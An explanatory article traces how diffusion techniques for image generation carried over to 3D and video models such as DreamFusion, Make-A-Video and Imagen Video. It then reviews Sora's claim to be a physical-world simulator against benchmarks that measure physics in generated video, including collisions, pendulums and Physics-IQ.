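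Ramesh told VentureBeat that nobody on the team had expected "such a drastic improvement in the results" when Alex Nichol first tried the technique. The formula isn't specific to still pictures, so it carried over to video unchanged. *Imagen Video* (Ho, Chan and colleagues, 2022) called it critical for making videos that follow the prompt, and the *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) still presents it as one of the field's foundations.

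Guidance can also inflate scores on automatic tests. CLIP picked the right caption for about 92 percent of Imagen Video's clips in one setting, but for only 86 percent of real clips. The generated clips scored higher because guidance had exaggerated the features that the test uses to match clips with captions, not because they were more faithful than real clips.

### Latent diffusion

Diffusion on pixels takes a lot of computation because a large network has to process the whole picture at every step. Latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, compresses the picture first. A color picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers, and Stable Diffusion's encoder reduces it to a latent of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, or 16,384 numbers. The diffusion model adds and removes noise only in this latent, and a decoder then converts the result back to pixels. According to *JVID*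 (2024), a paper on video generation, this drastically reduces memory use and speeds up both training and generation while preserving quality.

The first DALL-E also worked on compressed pictures, but it represented them with a fixed set of codes. Stable Diffusion's latents can take any value, which suits a method that adds and removes small amounts of noise. The idea of compressing images first did not necessarily come from DALL-E. Ramesh told VentureBeat that DALL-E owed a lot to VQ-VAE, an earlier DeepMind technique for breaking images into tokens.

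Compression is even more useful for video, which has many more pixels. Ethan He, who worked on video models at NVIDIA and then xAI, told the Latent Space podcast (*Why Video Agent models are next*) that a single picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would give a transformer a million tokens, too many to train on. Video developers therefore train a compressor before they train the generator.

### Captions written by machines

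Guidance can strengthen a caption's influence, but it cannot supply details missing from the training captions. For DALL-E 3, released in 2023, OpenAI trained a captioning model to write detailed descriptions of pictures and then trained the image generator mostly on those descriptions. For a photograph captioned "my son's toys," the captioning model might write "a red wooden cube on top of a blue one, on a gray carpet." Training then penalizes the generator for putting the cubes in the wrong order.

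This technique mattered even more for video than for images. He gave the example of a video of mountains titled "I'm so happy today." At NVIDIA, people first described videos by hand, in enough detail for a blind listener to imagine what happened. A model trained on these descriptions can then caption the rest. He said it was standard to train image and video models entirely on machine-captioned data, apart from a small share of examples with no text. OpenAI used the same technique for Sora.

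Machine-written captions can have flaws too, and the generator learns from them. The captioning model might confuse left with right, or not mention how many people are in a crowd.

### Shaping a 3D object with an image model

*DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) is a method for generating 3D objects from captions. There was no large collection of captioned 3D objects to train on, so the method used Google's image generator Imagen, which was frozen, meaning its parameters were left unchanged.

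DreamFusion stores an object as a neural radiance field, or NeRF. This is a small network that gives the color and opacity of any point in space. To draw a view, a renderer follows a line from the camera through each pixel and combines the colors and opacities along the way. The NeRF starts out random, and the program repeats four steps 15,000 times:

1. Pick a random camera position and a random light.
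2. Draw the object from there, at 64 by 64 pixels.
3. Add random noise to the drawing and have Imagen estimate that noise, given the caption.
4. Compare the estimate with the noise actually added, and adjust the NeRF accordingly.

The adjustment follows the gradient

∇L = E[ u(t) · (ε̃ − ε) · ∂x/∂θ ]

ε is the added noise, ε̃ is Imagen's guided estimate of it, and u(t) is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. The last factor describes how the drawing x changes when the NeRF's parameters θ change. E is an average over the random choices. The program moves the parameters opposite to the gradient.

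Suppose the program added noise of 0.4 to a pixel and Imagen's estimate of the noise is 0.6. The extra 0.2 is part of the pixel's original brightness, and counting it as noise implies that a picture fitting the caption would be darker there. The program therefore adjusts the NeRF to darken the pixel. Since the NeRF stores one object for all views, this also changes how the object looks from other angles.

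An exact calculation would also include a factor for how Imagen's estimate changes when the drawing changes. Poole and colleagues left it out because it took a lot of computation and was unreliable at low noise levels. They showed that the shortened formula is still the gradient of a measure of how far the noisy drawings are from the noisy pictures that Imagen would generate for the caption.

Each object took about an hour and a half to generate on four specialized chips. Poole and colleagues set the guidance strength to 100, far above the usual level for pictures, because weaker guidance left the objects too smooth. But the colors were often too strong, and repeated runs with the same caption produced nearly the same object. The researchers suspected that the formula causes this, since it favors the most typical result over varied ones.

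### Why the bulldog had several faces

In a simple version of DreamFusion, the caption "A bulldog is wearing a black pirate hat" produced a dog with several faces. Imagen evaluates each view of the object separately. Pictures of dogs usually show the face, so adding a face makes a view more plausible, even from behind. Every view can look like a good picture of a bulldog even though the whole object is impossible.

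Poole and colleagues reduced the problem by adding "front view," "side view" or "back view" to the caption, depending on the camera's position. Adding "back view" to a caption about a bulldog, for example, makes a face less likely to appear on the back of the dog. The fix is limited by how well Imagen distinguishes those views.

DreamFusion also tended to paint scenes onto flat surfaces, because from some angles a flat picture of a squirrel looks the same as a solid squirrel. To discourage this, the program sometimes drew the object in plain white under a random light, so that a flat picture would look blank but a solid squirrel would show shading. This helped, but the final version still sometimes painted a whole scene onto one surface. Poole and colleagues noted that the difficulty is fundamental, because many 3D worlds produce the same 2D picture.

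They tested the shapes by rendering them without color and having CLIP choose the right caption from a set. Across 153 captions, CLIP was right 58.5 percent of the time. The team's rebuilt version of an earlier method, which used CLIP in place of a diffusion model, scored 1.4 percent, close to guessing. When the team scored colored renderings without lighting, the simple version that produced the multi-headed dog did best. Scoring pictures one at a time misses faults that appear only across several views.

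Unlike the first DALL-E, DreamFusion stores a shape, as a 3D rendering engine does. The NeRF and the renderer keep the views of that shape consistent. Imagen supplies information about how things look from different sides, which was enough to produce recognizable solid objects without any 3D training data. The results were static single objects and small scenes.

Other researchers quickly built on the method. *Magic3D* (2022) first makes a rough object, then refines it at higher resolution with a latent diffusion model. In February 2023, *Text-driven Visual Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Prior* listed three other systems that had applied DreamFusion's approach to latent diffusion models.

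### Adding time to an image model

Researchers also applied the first DALL-E's method to video. CogVideo, from May 2022, added layers for time to a frozen copy of CogView 2, an image generator that Meta's researchers describe as a variant of the DALL-E approach. In April 2022, the same month as DALL-E 2, *Video Diffusion Models* had found that the standard diffusion method for pictures worked for short videos with few changes. Both projects trained on about 10 million captioned videos, far fewer than the captioned pictures available.

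In *Make-A-Video*, Singer, Polyak and colleagues (2022) aimed to teach a model "what the world looks like" from captioned pictures and "how the world moves" from videos without captions. They first trained an image generator with the same core parts as DALL-E 2 on 2.3 billion captioned pictures, then extended it with 20 million video clips.

The image generator contains layers that combine information from different parts of a picture. Singer and colleagues kept these spatial layers, with their parameters already trained on pictures, and added a temporal layer after each one to combine information from the same place in different frames. The new layers initially passed their input on unchanged, so the network began by producing 16 pictures that each fitted the caption but were unrelated to one another. Training on video then adjusted both the old and new layers so that the network produced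 16 consecutive frames instead.

Make-A-Video's prior, the only part that receives the caption, was not trained on video. Another network added frames between the initial 16 frames to bring the total to 76, and others increased the resolution. On 300 prompts collected from the public, raters preferred Make-A-Video to CogVideo 77 percent of the time for quality and 71 percent for matching the text.

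This division of labor has a drawback, which Singer and colleagues acknowledged. A photograph of a person waving looks the same whether the hand is moving left or right, so a model that learns the meaning of words only from pictures cannot learn the difference between "waving left to right" and "waving right to left." Silent, uncaptioned video includes both movements but doesn't label them. This limits what a model can learn about the world from captioned pictures, however many it is trained on.

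Imagen Video's developers extended Imagen's design to video, but they trained new diffusion models on images and videos together instead of starting from a finished image generator. They treated each image as a one-frame video and switched off the temporal layers for it. The training data included 14 million captioned videos and about 460 million captioned images. The only large pretrained component was a frozen language model that encodes the prompt, as in Imagen.

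Imagen Video learned things from pictures that its training videos did not contain. For example, it could generate a video of a cat eating from a bowl in the style of Van Gogh, even though ordinary videos show few moving paintings. It had learned the style from pictures and the movement from video.

Imagen Video uses seven diffusion models in sequence. The first makes a video of 16 frames, each 40 by 24 pixels, and the others add frames and detail to produce a 5.3-second clip of 128 frames, each 1,280 by 768 pixels. Generating a batch of clips took 618 seconds, or 35 seconds after the team trained the models to work in fewer steps. Even 35 seconds was too slow for a world that has to react to a player.

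| System | What it took from image generation | What was new | Data for the new part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamFusion | Imagen's 64-by-64 model, unchanged | A NeRF for each object | None |
| Make-A-Video | A complete image generator similar to DALL-E 2 | Temporal layers and a network that adds frames | 20 million videos without captions |
| Imagen Video | Imagen's design and text encoder, plus captioned pictures | Temporal layers, with all diffusion models trained on pictures and video | 14 million captioned videos |

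Ho, Chan and colleagues also found that generating video was harder than generating images. Imagen's developers had seen little benefit from enlarging their image diffusion model, but the first model in Imagen Video kept improving as it grew from 500 million parameters to 5.6 billion.

### Do image models represent depth?

DreamFusion's success suggests that image models contain some information about three-dimensional shape. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for this information directly inside Stable Diffusion, which was trained on images without depth measurements.

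Chen and colleagues used probes, which are very simple models trained to extract one kind of information from the activity inside a network. They trained one probe to separate the main object from the background and another to estimate how near each part of the scene was. A probe this simple can do little calculation of its own, so if it succeeds, the information is probably present in the network in a fairly direct form. They trained the probes on 246 generated pictures and tested them on 371 others.

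The score for the main object measures, from 0 to 1, how much the probe's answer overlaps the correct area. Two 100-pixel areas that share 85 pixels would score 0.85. The probes averaged 0.85 on Stable Diffusion and at most 0.30 on a copy of the network with random parameters. For depth, the average error was 0.47 on Stable Diffusion and at least 0.95 on the random copy.

By the fifth of 15 generation steps, the probes did nearly as well as at the end, although a person looking at the picture would still have seen mostly noise. A standard program for estimating depth from pictures failed until the eleventh step. The network seems to form the layout of a scene before filling in the details.

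A probe might find information that the network never uses. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal activity so that the probe's output placed the main object about 100 pixels away, while keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. The object in the resulting pictures tended to move to the new place, with a median overlap of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the baseline. Changing the depth information had a similar effect. This is good evidence that Stable Diffusion uses a representation of the scene's layout to draw the picture.

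One limit of the experiment is that its "correct" answers came from other AI models, because generated scenes have no true depth to measure. Chen and colleagues also kept only 617 of the original 1,000 pictures, removing those that were visibly distorted or had no depth, such as black-and-white comics. A more important limit is that a depth map covers only what the camera can see. It records that a dog's nose is nearer than its ears but not what the back of the dog looks like, so it would not prevent DreamFusion's extra faces.

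### Do their pictures obey the rules of perspective?

In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) examined the finished pictures instead of the network. In a photograph, parallel lines in the scene, such as the edges of a straight road, point toward a shared vanishing point, and shadows have to fit the position of the light. They tested whether pictures from four image generators, including a later version of Stable Diffusion, followed such rules as well as photographs did.

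They trained three classifiers to tell generated pictures from real ones without access to the pictures themselves. The first received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, the second only the straight lines, and the third only an estimate of the perspective at each point. To make the task hard, they tested the classifiers on pictures that an ordinary detector had misjudged or been unsure about.

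All three classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97, depending on the method and the type of scene. The score is the chance that a classifier rates a random generated picture as more likely to be fake than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Sarkar and colleagues concluded that the generators could not reliably reproduce the geometry of real images.

This test addresses a question left open by the first DALL-E, whose plausible shadows might only have copied a familiar pattern. But generated pictures can differ statistically from photographs without containing errors. A generator that showed rooms from straight ahead more often than ordinary photographs do, for example, would produce different lines without breaking any rule of geometry. The team reduced the risk of mistaking such differences for errors by generating pictures from captions of the real photographs. Maps of what the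 classifiers had relied on also pointed to misaligned lines and shadows. The scores still don't measure what share of the pictures contained a real mistake.

The two studies are compatible because a generator can represent which parts of a scene are near and which are far without making every line meet at exactly the right point. Imagen Video could similarly generate a rotating house or a car made of sushi that roughly kept its shape, but Ho, Chan and colleagues noted that the consistency was not exact. Few people would notice a slightly wrong vanishing point in a single picture, but the same kind of error could make a wall bend or a room change size in a world that a player walks through.

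Image generators have improved since 2023, but precise geometry remains difficult for them, as their low GenOlympiad scores on spatial and 3D reasoning suggest.

### What later systems inherited

Methods transferred most easily from image generators to video generators. Diffusion, guidance, latent compression and machine-written captions all worked for video after fairly small changes.

Developers mainly reused a model's weights, its learned parameters, when the company behind it had released them. OpenAI kept DALL-E's source code private, and VentureBeat named this as a reason others developed open alternatives. Stable Diffusion then became a common starting point, and *JVID* cites many projects that further trained its weights for specific tasks. In *Align your Latents* (2023), Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues extended latent diffusion from pictures to video, including driving scenes of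 512 by 1,024 pixels. GameNGen, a 2024 system that generates a playable version of Doom, also began with Stable Diffusion's weights.

Starting from an image model remains standard practice, according to He, who said pictures are much cheaper to train on. He also said a diffusion model learns what words mean only from the captions it trains on. A developer can afford a billion captioned pictures but perhaps only 10 million captioned videos, whose captions may contain too little language for the model to learn to follow users' requests. He was describing the field in general and declined to give details of xAI's own process.

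Many of the same people worked on image generators and on 3D or video generators. Jonathan Ho and Ajay Jain co-wrote the 2020 diffusion paper, and Ho later worked on Imagen Video and Jain on DreamFusion. Tim Salimans, who developed classifier-free guidance with Ho, also worked on Imagen Video, as did DreamFusion's Ben Poole. Andreas Blattmann and Robin Rombach helped invent latent diffusion before adapting it to video. None of these researchers co-wrote the DALL-E or DALL-E 2 papers, so in this respect the early 3D and video generators came from diffusion research more broadly.

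Video generators also built on language models. Imagen Video used one to encode its prompts, and language models can help write training captions and rewrite users' requests. He has come to believe that video models get their intelligence mainly from language models, not from training on video. If so, better image generators may contribute less to future progress than they did in 2022.

A generated world needs several things that image generators did not provide. Make-A-Video and Imagen Video learned movement from video, and DreamFusion used a NeRF to keep an object consistent from every angle. Developers of interactive worlds also needed other data to teach their models about actions.

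## 2024 to 2026: Sora, the "world simulator" claim and tests of physics

The video generators of 2022 produced clips of a few seconds. On February 15, 2024, OpenAI presented Sora, which could turn a caption into up to a minute of high-definition video. OpenAI, which had once compared DALL-E to part of a 3D rendering engine, now suggested that video generators could become simulators of the physical world. Other researchers could test this claim more strictly than most claims, because the speed of a falling ball, for example, can be calculated exactly and compared with the video.

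### How Sora works

OpenAI's technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), outlines Sora's method but omits the model's size and other details of its construction. A network first compresses a video into a latent, a representation that is smaller in height, width and duration. Sora then cuts the latent into patches, each covering a small part of the picture for a short stretch of time, which serve as tokens for a transformer. OpenAI did not publish the real figures, but a latent with 30 time steps, each a grid of 40 by 60 cells, would give the transformer 18,000 tokens if each patch covered 2 by 2 cells in one time step.

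Sora is a diffusion model whose transformer predicts clean patches from noisy ones and a caption. It starts from a grid of noise whose dimensions set the video's shape and length. Like Imagen Video, it treats a picture as a one-frame video, so OpenAI could train it on pictures and videos together. Earlier developers usually cropped or trimmed training videos to a standard size. OpenAI kept the original shapes and found that this improved framing, since a model trained on square crops sometimes showed only part of its subject. As with DALL-E 3, OpenAI trained Sora on machine-written captions.

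Sora works on all the frames of a clip at once, so an early frame can depend on a later one. OpenAI demonstrated this by having Sora extend one segment backward in time to make three clips that begin differently and end the same way. By contrast, a physics engine, the part of a video game that calculates how objects move, normally works out each moment from the one before it, as did the predictor in Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 world model.

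### What OpenAI claimed and showed

The report's main claim is that scaling up video generators is "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world." This is a forecast about later models. OpenAI wrote in the opening summary that its results "suggest" this, and in the last paragraph that Sora's abilities "demonstrate" a slightly weaker version that omits "general purpose." On its launch page, *Sora*, OpenAI also claimed that the model already understood what a user asks for and "how those things exist in the physical world."

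OpenAI offered several kinds of evidence. When the camera moved, people and scenery moved consistently through three-dimensional space. People, animals and objects could persist while hidden or out of frame. A painter could leave lasting strokes on a canvas, and a man could leave bite marks in a burger. When a caption mentioned Minecraft, Sora generated both the game's world and a player moving through it. OpenAI had not built in any special knowledge of objects or space, and called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale." It also showed that the quality of clips made from the same prompts and starting noise improved markedly as training went on.

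OpenAI's launch page and report for Sora differ on how well objects persist. On the launch page, the company wrote that it had "solved a challenging problem" by letting the model work on many frames at a time, so that a subject stays the same after it leaves the view. In the report, it wrote that Sora did this "often, though not always."

OpenAI acknowledged other failures. Sora did not accurately model glass shattering, objects could appear from nowhere, and long videos could become incoherent. Eating did not always change the food, so a person might bite a cookie and leave no mark. A simulator with a rule that biting removes food would apply it to cookies as well as burgers, so Sora seems to have reproduced the effect in some scenes without such a rule.

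All of this evidence is example clips. OpenAI stated that the launch videos were unmodified, but it gave no success rates and did not measure the accuracy of the physics. The comparison over the course of training supports the claim that more computation makes video look better, but better-looking video does not necessarily have more accurate physics. The Minecraft clips are also easy to overrate, because Sora controlled the player without human input and the internet has a lot of Minecraft video to learn from.

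### Depicting a fall and simulating one

A physics engine simulates a falling ball by storing its height and speed and applying the rule for gravity at every time step. A flip book can depict the same fall with identical pictures, but only the engine can calculate what would have happened if the ball had fallen from twice the height.

In the 2024 essay *Are Video Generation Models World Simulators?*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière compared Sora with physics engines and with the "intuitive physics engine" that some cognitive scientists believe people have, a rough mental simulation that lets them guess whether a stack of plates will topple. On this analysis, Sora does not simulate events the way a physics engine does. It might still have a world model in a weaker sense, if its internal activity represents physical properties of a scene and those representations shape the video.

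The question is therefore partly about what happens inside the network. The experiments on Stable Diffusion described earlier gave evidence that the network represents depth in still pictures, since changing the depth information inside it changed the picture. For a video of a falling ball, researchers would look for something inside the network that represents speed and check whether changing it changes the fall. Outsiders could not do this with Sora because OpenAI did not release the model's weights, so they had to judge it by its videos.

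Videos can show whether a model responds correctly to changed conditions, but only if the prompt sets up the starting scene without stating the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generated apple falls, the model may have inferred the scene's dynamics, or it may simply have followed a prompt that said the apple falls.

### One collision, worked through

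Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators with a design like Sora's only on videos of simulated shapes, without prompts. In the simplest videos, a ball moves sideways at constant speed. In others, a moving ball falls under gravity, or two balls of different sizes collide and bounce apart without losing energy. The generator receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's speed, and must produce the rest of a 32-frame video.

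Suppose a ball with a radius of 0.7 moves right at speed 3, and a ball with twice that radius moves left at speed 2. All the balls have the same density, so in this two-dimensional world the larger one has four times the mass. If m is mass and v is velocity, with movement to the left counted as negative, the conservation of momentum and energy gives the velocities after the collision:

v₁′ = [(m₁ − m₂)·v₁ + 2·m₂·v₂] / (m₁ + m₂) = [(1 − 4)·3 + 2·4·(−2)] / 5 = −5

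v₂′ = [(m₂ − m₁)·v₂ + 2·m₁·v₁] / (m₁ + m₂) = [(4 − 1)·(−2) + 2·1·3] / 5 = 0

The large ball stops, and the small one flies back at speed 5. Kang and colleagues located the balls in every generated frame, calculated their velocities and averaged the differences from the correct values. A video in which the small ball flew back at 4.6 and the large one kept moving at 0.2 would have an error of 0.3.

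They first tested the models on new videos whose speeds and sizes lay within the ranges used in training. The models were almost perfectly accurate, and they improved with more parameters and training data. For a single ball at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with 30,000 training videos to 0.012 for a model with 310 million parameters and 3 million videos. The correct videos, measured the same way, have an error of 0.010, so the larger model could hardly have improved further.

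The other tests were out of distribution, with speeds or sizes beyond the training ranges. On these, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data did not reliably help. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A model larger than both, with 456 million parameters, did no better.

In another collision experiment, Kang and colleagues removed a block of speed combinations from the middle of the training range, and the models handled these unfamiliar cases well. They made large errors only when the speeds lay outside the whole training range. The models had not learned that doubling both speeds before a collision doubles both speeds after it, a simple rule that would have let them predict faster collisions from familiar ones. In the example above, doubling the speeds would mean that the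 balls approach at 6 and 4 and the small one flies back at 10.

### What the models copied

Kang and colleagues found that a model given an unfamiliar case tended to imitate the most similar training video. They trained one on balls moving at constant speeds between 2.5 and 4.0, then gave it slower balls. Each ball should have kept its speed, but the model sped them up toward the speeds in its training videos. When the training set also included mirror images of the videos, in which the balls moved the other way, a slow ball sometimes turned around right after the three frames the model was given. A fast ball going backward was apparently a close match for a slow ball going forward.

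Further experiments tested which features the models used to find a match. When a model trained on red balls and blue squares was shown a red square, it turned the square into a ball as soon as it had to generate its own frames. The researchers found no exceptions in 1,400 tests of color against shape. They then compared the features in pairs and found that the models relied most on color, followed by size, speed and shape. This might help explain why objects in generated videos change shape so often, although a ranking based on circles and squares might not hold for ordinary footage.

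The study also has more encouraging results. In a harder task, four of eight kinds of objects, such as jars, bars and balls, fall and knock into each other. Kang and colleagues trained models on some of the 70 possible combinations and had people judge videos of ten others.

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Physically wrong videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 67% |
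| 30 | 3 million | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 10% |

A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations got 24 percent wrong, so model size also mattered. Kang and colleagues concluded that developers should use more varied combinations, not just more video. Their table does not quite establish this, because the number of videos increased along with the variety.

Given these results, OpenAI's forecast could still come true without its models learning any physical laws. If the training data covers enough combinations, most everyday scenes will fall between familiar cases, and models can generate them by imitation. The laws would matter for scenes that nobody has filmed, which are often the ones people most want to simulate.

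### A lamp in an earthquake

The models in that study were trained only on simple shapes. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues instead started with six video generators already trained on general video, and trained each one further on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. This further training rewarded only predicting the video, with no penalty for breaking physical laws. Before it, none of the six generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

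A pendulum allows a subtle test. For small swings, the time per swing hardly depends on how wide the swing is. For wider ones it grows slightly:

T ≈ T₀ · (1 + θ² / 16)

Here T₀ is the time for very small swings and θ is the largest angle, in radians. A lamp that takes 2 seconds per swing at 10 degrees takes about 2.14 seconds at 60 degrees. This effect accounted for only 0.74 percent of the squared movement in the training videos, so a model could have ignored it with almost no loss of accuracy. Five of the six models still reproduced it.

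Li and colleagues also changed the earthquake halfway through, by weakening it, replacing it with another or stopping it. This kind of intervention distinguishes a simulation from a fixed sequence of images. The best model, Wan 2.2, followed 60 of 63 such changes accurately, and the worst followed 27.

This success can be narrow. Given a single frame of a lamp released from 60 degrees, HunyuanVideo-1.5 generated a video in which the lamp stayed frozen in the air. Given two seconds of real footage of the lamp swinging and ending in the same position, it generated the rest of the swing correctly. Every training video had begun with a lamp at rest, which may be why the model generated no motion from a single frame.

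The experiment is good evidence against the view that video generators can only copy appearances, but it does not overturn the results with the colliding balls. The new lamps were only modestly longer than those in training, at up to 1.76 meters compared with 1.51 meters. The models also needed special training for this one kind of motion. In similar tests with a rocking block, they reproduced brief impacts less accurately than steady movement.

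### Physics-IQ: filming the right answer

Simulated videos have known answers but look nothing like the footage that commercial generators train on. For the Physics-IQ test in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed real events instead. They staged 66 scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, a kettlebell or a sheet of paper landing on a pillow, and a burning match going into a glass of water. They filmed each scene twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos.

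A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that segment, and generates the next five seconds. In the domino scene, the segment ends after the first domino tips but before it touches the second. In a correct continuation, the dominoes fall as far as the duck and the rest stay standing.

To score this, a program marks every part of the picture where something moves and compares the real and generated videos:

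spatial score = area with motion in both videos / area with motion in either video

Suppose the real dominoes cover 100 squares as they fall, and the model's video shows the whole row falling, covering those squares and 100 more. The spatial score is 100 / 200, or 0.5. A second measure also accounts for when the motion happens, a third for how much of it there is, and a fourth compares the pixels directly. Real events vary, so even two recordings of the same scene average only 0.678 on the spatial score. Motamed and colleagues therefore set the total for a pair of real recordings at 100.

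The best of eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet that receives several frames, scored 29.5. Sora came last with 10.0. Motamed and colleagues separately tested how real the videos looked. They showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret video, one real and one generated clip and asked which was fake. An accuracy of 50 percent would mean Gemini could not distinguish them.

| Model | Physics-IQ score | How often Gemini spotted the fake |
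|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet (several frames) | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere (several frames) | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora was by far the most convincing model and the least physically accurate. Across all eight models, realism and physical accuracy were not significantly correlated. With only eight models, though, a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.7 to count as significant. The two may still be related, but the result shows that one cannot infer a model's physical accuracy from how realistic its videos look.

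Sora often cut to another view although the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and this affected its score because a cut makes the whole picture count as motion. Motamed and colleagues expected the score to rise substantially if a later version kept the camera still. They also acknowledged that their measures are proxies for physics and do not directly test any physical law.

Some errors were clearly physical. After the match touched the water, Runway Gen 3 generated a candle, which the match then lit. Each frame looked good, but the sequence was impossible. Matches often appear near candles, so this resembles the imitation Kang and colleagues had found. Lumiere turned a red pool table green, the color of most pool tables. The models also had successes, including VideoPoet's paint smearing across glass.

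### Sora 2 and a score that fell

OpenAI released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, and presented better physics as one of its main advances. According to the launch post, earlier models would distort reality to satisfy a prompt, so a basketball that missed the hoop might jump into it, whereas in Sora 2 it would bounce off the backboard. OpenAI argued that a useful simulator has to model failure as well as success. This directly addresses the worry about the falling apple, since the prompt would no longer decide the outcome.

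*OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Sequoia Capital's interview with three members of the team, describes a long-term vision in which people have copies of themselves "running around in Sora" that do tasks and report back to the physical world. Those reports would be of little use unless events in Sora followed the same rules as events in the physical world.

Outside tests of Sora 2 gave mixed results. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to write and answer questions about generated videos. Sora 2 scored 0.95 out of 1 for showing the right objects, 0.75 for the right actions and 0.69 for the right physics. Google's Veo 3 scored nearly the same, at 0.98, 0.78 and 0.68.

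In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the Physics-IQ benchmark and found faults in more than half of its 198 test cases. The prompt was unclear or wrong in 69 cases, and the recording contained motion unrelated to the experiment in 59. They rewrote the prompts so that a person could predict the result from the prompt and the first frame without the prompt giving it away. They also removed the unrelated motion and changed the scoring to give every case equal weight.

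| Model | Original prompts | Improved prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2, October 2025 | 40.6 | not tested |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2, April 2026 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

With the same prompts, Sora 2's score fell from 40.6 in October 2025, shortly after its release, to 15.7 in April 2026. A run in December 2025 had already scored only 16.0. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop but did not explain it. Unwanted camera movement accounts for part of the low score, because the improved prompts reduced the movement and raised the score. OpenAI may have changed the model without renaming it. The October result comes from a single run, and nobody can repeat it because only OpenAI controls the model.

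### Measuring the laws directly

Comparing a generated video with a recording is an unreliable test of physics, because a ball can take a different path from the filmed one and still obey physical laws. Asking an AI model to judge is not much more reliable. In Pothiraj and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4 percent of the questions about objects but only 64.6 percent of those about physics.

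The tests from the fall of 2026 measure quantities in the videos and compare them with what physical laws predict. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 40 experiments and collected 1,280 videos from eight models. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should travel four times as far horizontally as it rises, whatever its speed. A separate AI model checks only whether the objects stay recognizable, which counts for 15 of the 100 points. To check their measuring program, Gao and colleagues ran it on animations that followed the laws, which averaged 97.5 points for physics.

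ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with an overall score of 57.8, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.9. Every model scored above 93 when water had to settle at the same level in connected containers, but the average score for free fall was 26.6, even though all the free-fall videos passed the check for recognizable objects. The best score for collisions between balls of equal mass was 26.1, so collisions remain hard even for models far larger than those Kang and colleagues trained.

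Two experiments involve melting ice. When a floating ice cube melts in a glass of fresh water, the water level stays the same. If the ice contains a stone, the level falls, because the floating ice had to displace enough water to support the stone's weight, while a stone on the bottom displaces only its own volume. Seedance scored 95.6 on plain ice, but no model, including Seedance, got any physics points on the ice with a stone. A model could produce Seedance's pattern of scores by always keeping the water level the same, without representing how objects float.

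Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysQ2QBench*, asked how far accuracy goes beyond the right general behavior. They used the same kinds of scene for increasingly strict tests. A released ball should fall, and a ball released from higher up should land later. The stricter tests compare numbers. After twice the time, a ball should have fallen four times as far, and two balls released from different heights should take times in the ratio

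t₁ / t₂ = √(h₁ / h₂)

where h is the distance fallen. On these numerical tests, a score of 0.75 means that a measured ratio is a quarter too low or a third too high. Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3 together averaged 0.76 for ratios within one object's motion and 0.67 for ratios between two objects. All eight models did worse, on average, when they had to get two objects right relative to each other.

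The two leading models tended to make different objects behave too much alike. If one ball falls four times as far as another, it should take twice as long. Cui and colleagues measured the share of such differences that the videos preserved, on a logarithmic scale, and found medians of 0.330 for Seedance and 0.168 for MiniMax. At those values, the longer fall would take only about 1.26 or 1.12 times as long. About three quarters of the two models' videos understated the differences. The ball with the shorter fall would still land first, so most viewers would notice nothing wrong.

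The models did worst on optics when the researchers changed one condition and checked whether the result changed to match. If the direction of a beam of light changed, the models often failed to change its reflection accordingly. The eight models averaged 0.12 out of 1 on such changes in optics, against 0.73 in electromagnetism, where a needle or dial often shows the effect. By the standard of the flip book, current models simulate only some of the phenomena they depict.

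### Did scale close the gap?

OpenAI's forecast was about scaling, so the trend matters more than any single score. On the original Physics-IQ test, the best model working from a single frame scored 22.8 in January 2025. With the same prompts and recordings, Rädsch and colleagues measured 35.4 for Wan 2.2 in 2026 and 42.8 for Sora 2 in its October 2025 run. They also cite a score of 62.6 for a system that guides a video generator with a separate world model, of the kind Yann LeCun prefers to models that generate pixels. Progress has been substantial, but 62.6 is still far below the 100 that a real recording scores, and it did not come from a larger video generator alone.

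It is hard to know how much of the progress came from scale, because OpenAI, ByteDance and MiniMax keep the sizes of their models private. NVIDIA's Cosmos models allow a rough comparison, because Cui and colleagues tested three successive versions with 14 billion parameters each. On motion and energy, the scores for ratios between objects rose from 0.32 to 0.45 to 0.48. The number of parameters cannot explain that improvement, though more training or better data could. Kang and colleagues' experiment is still the only controlled test of scale. It found that scale helped with familiar situations and new combinations of familiar objects, but not with speeds and sizes outside the training range.

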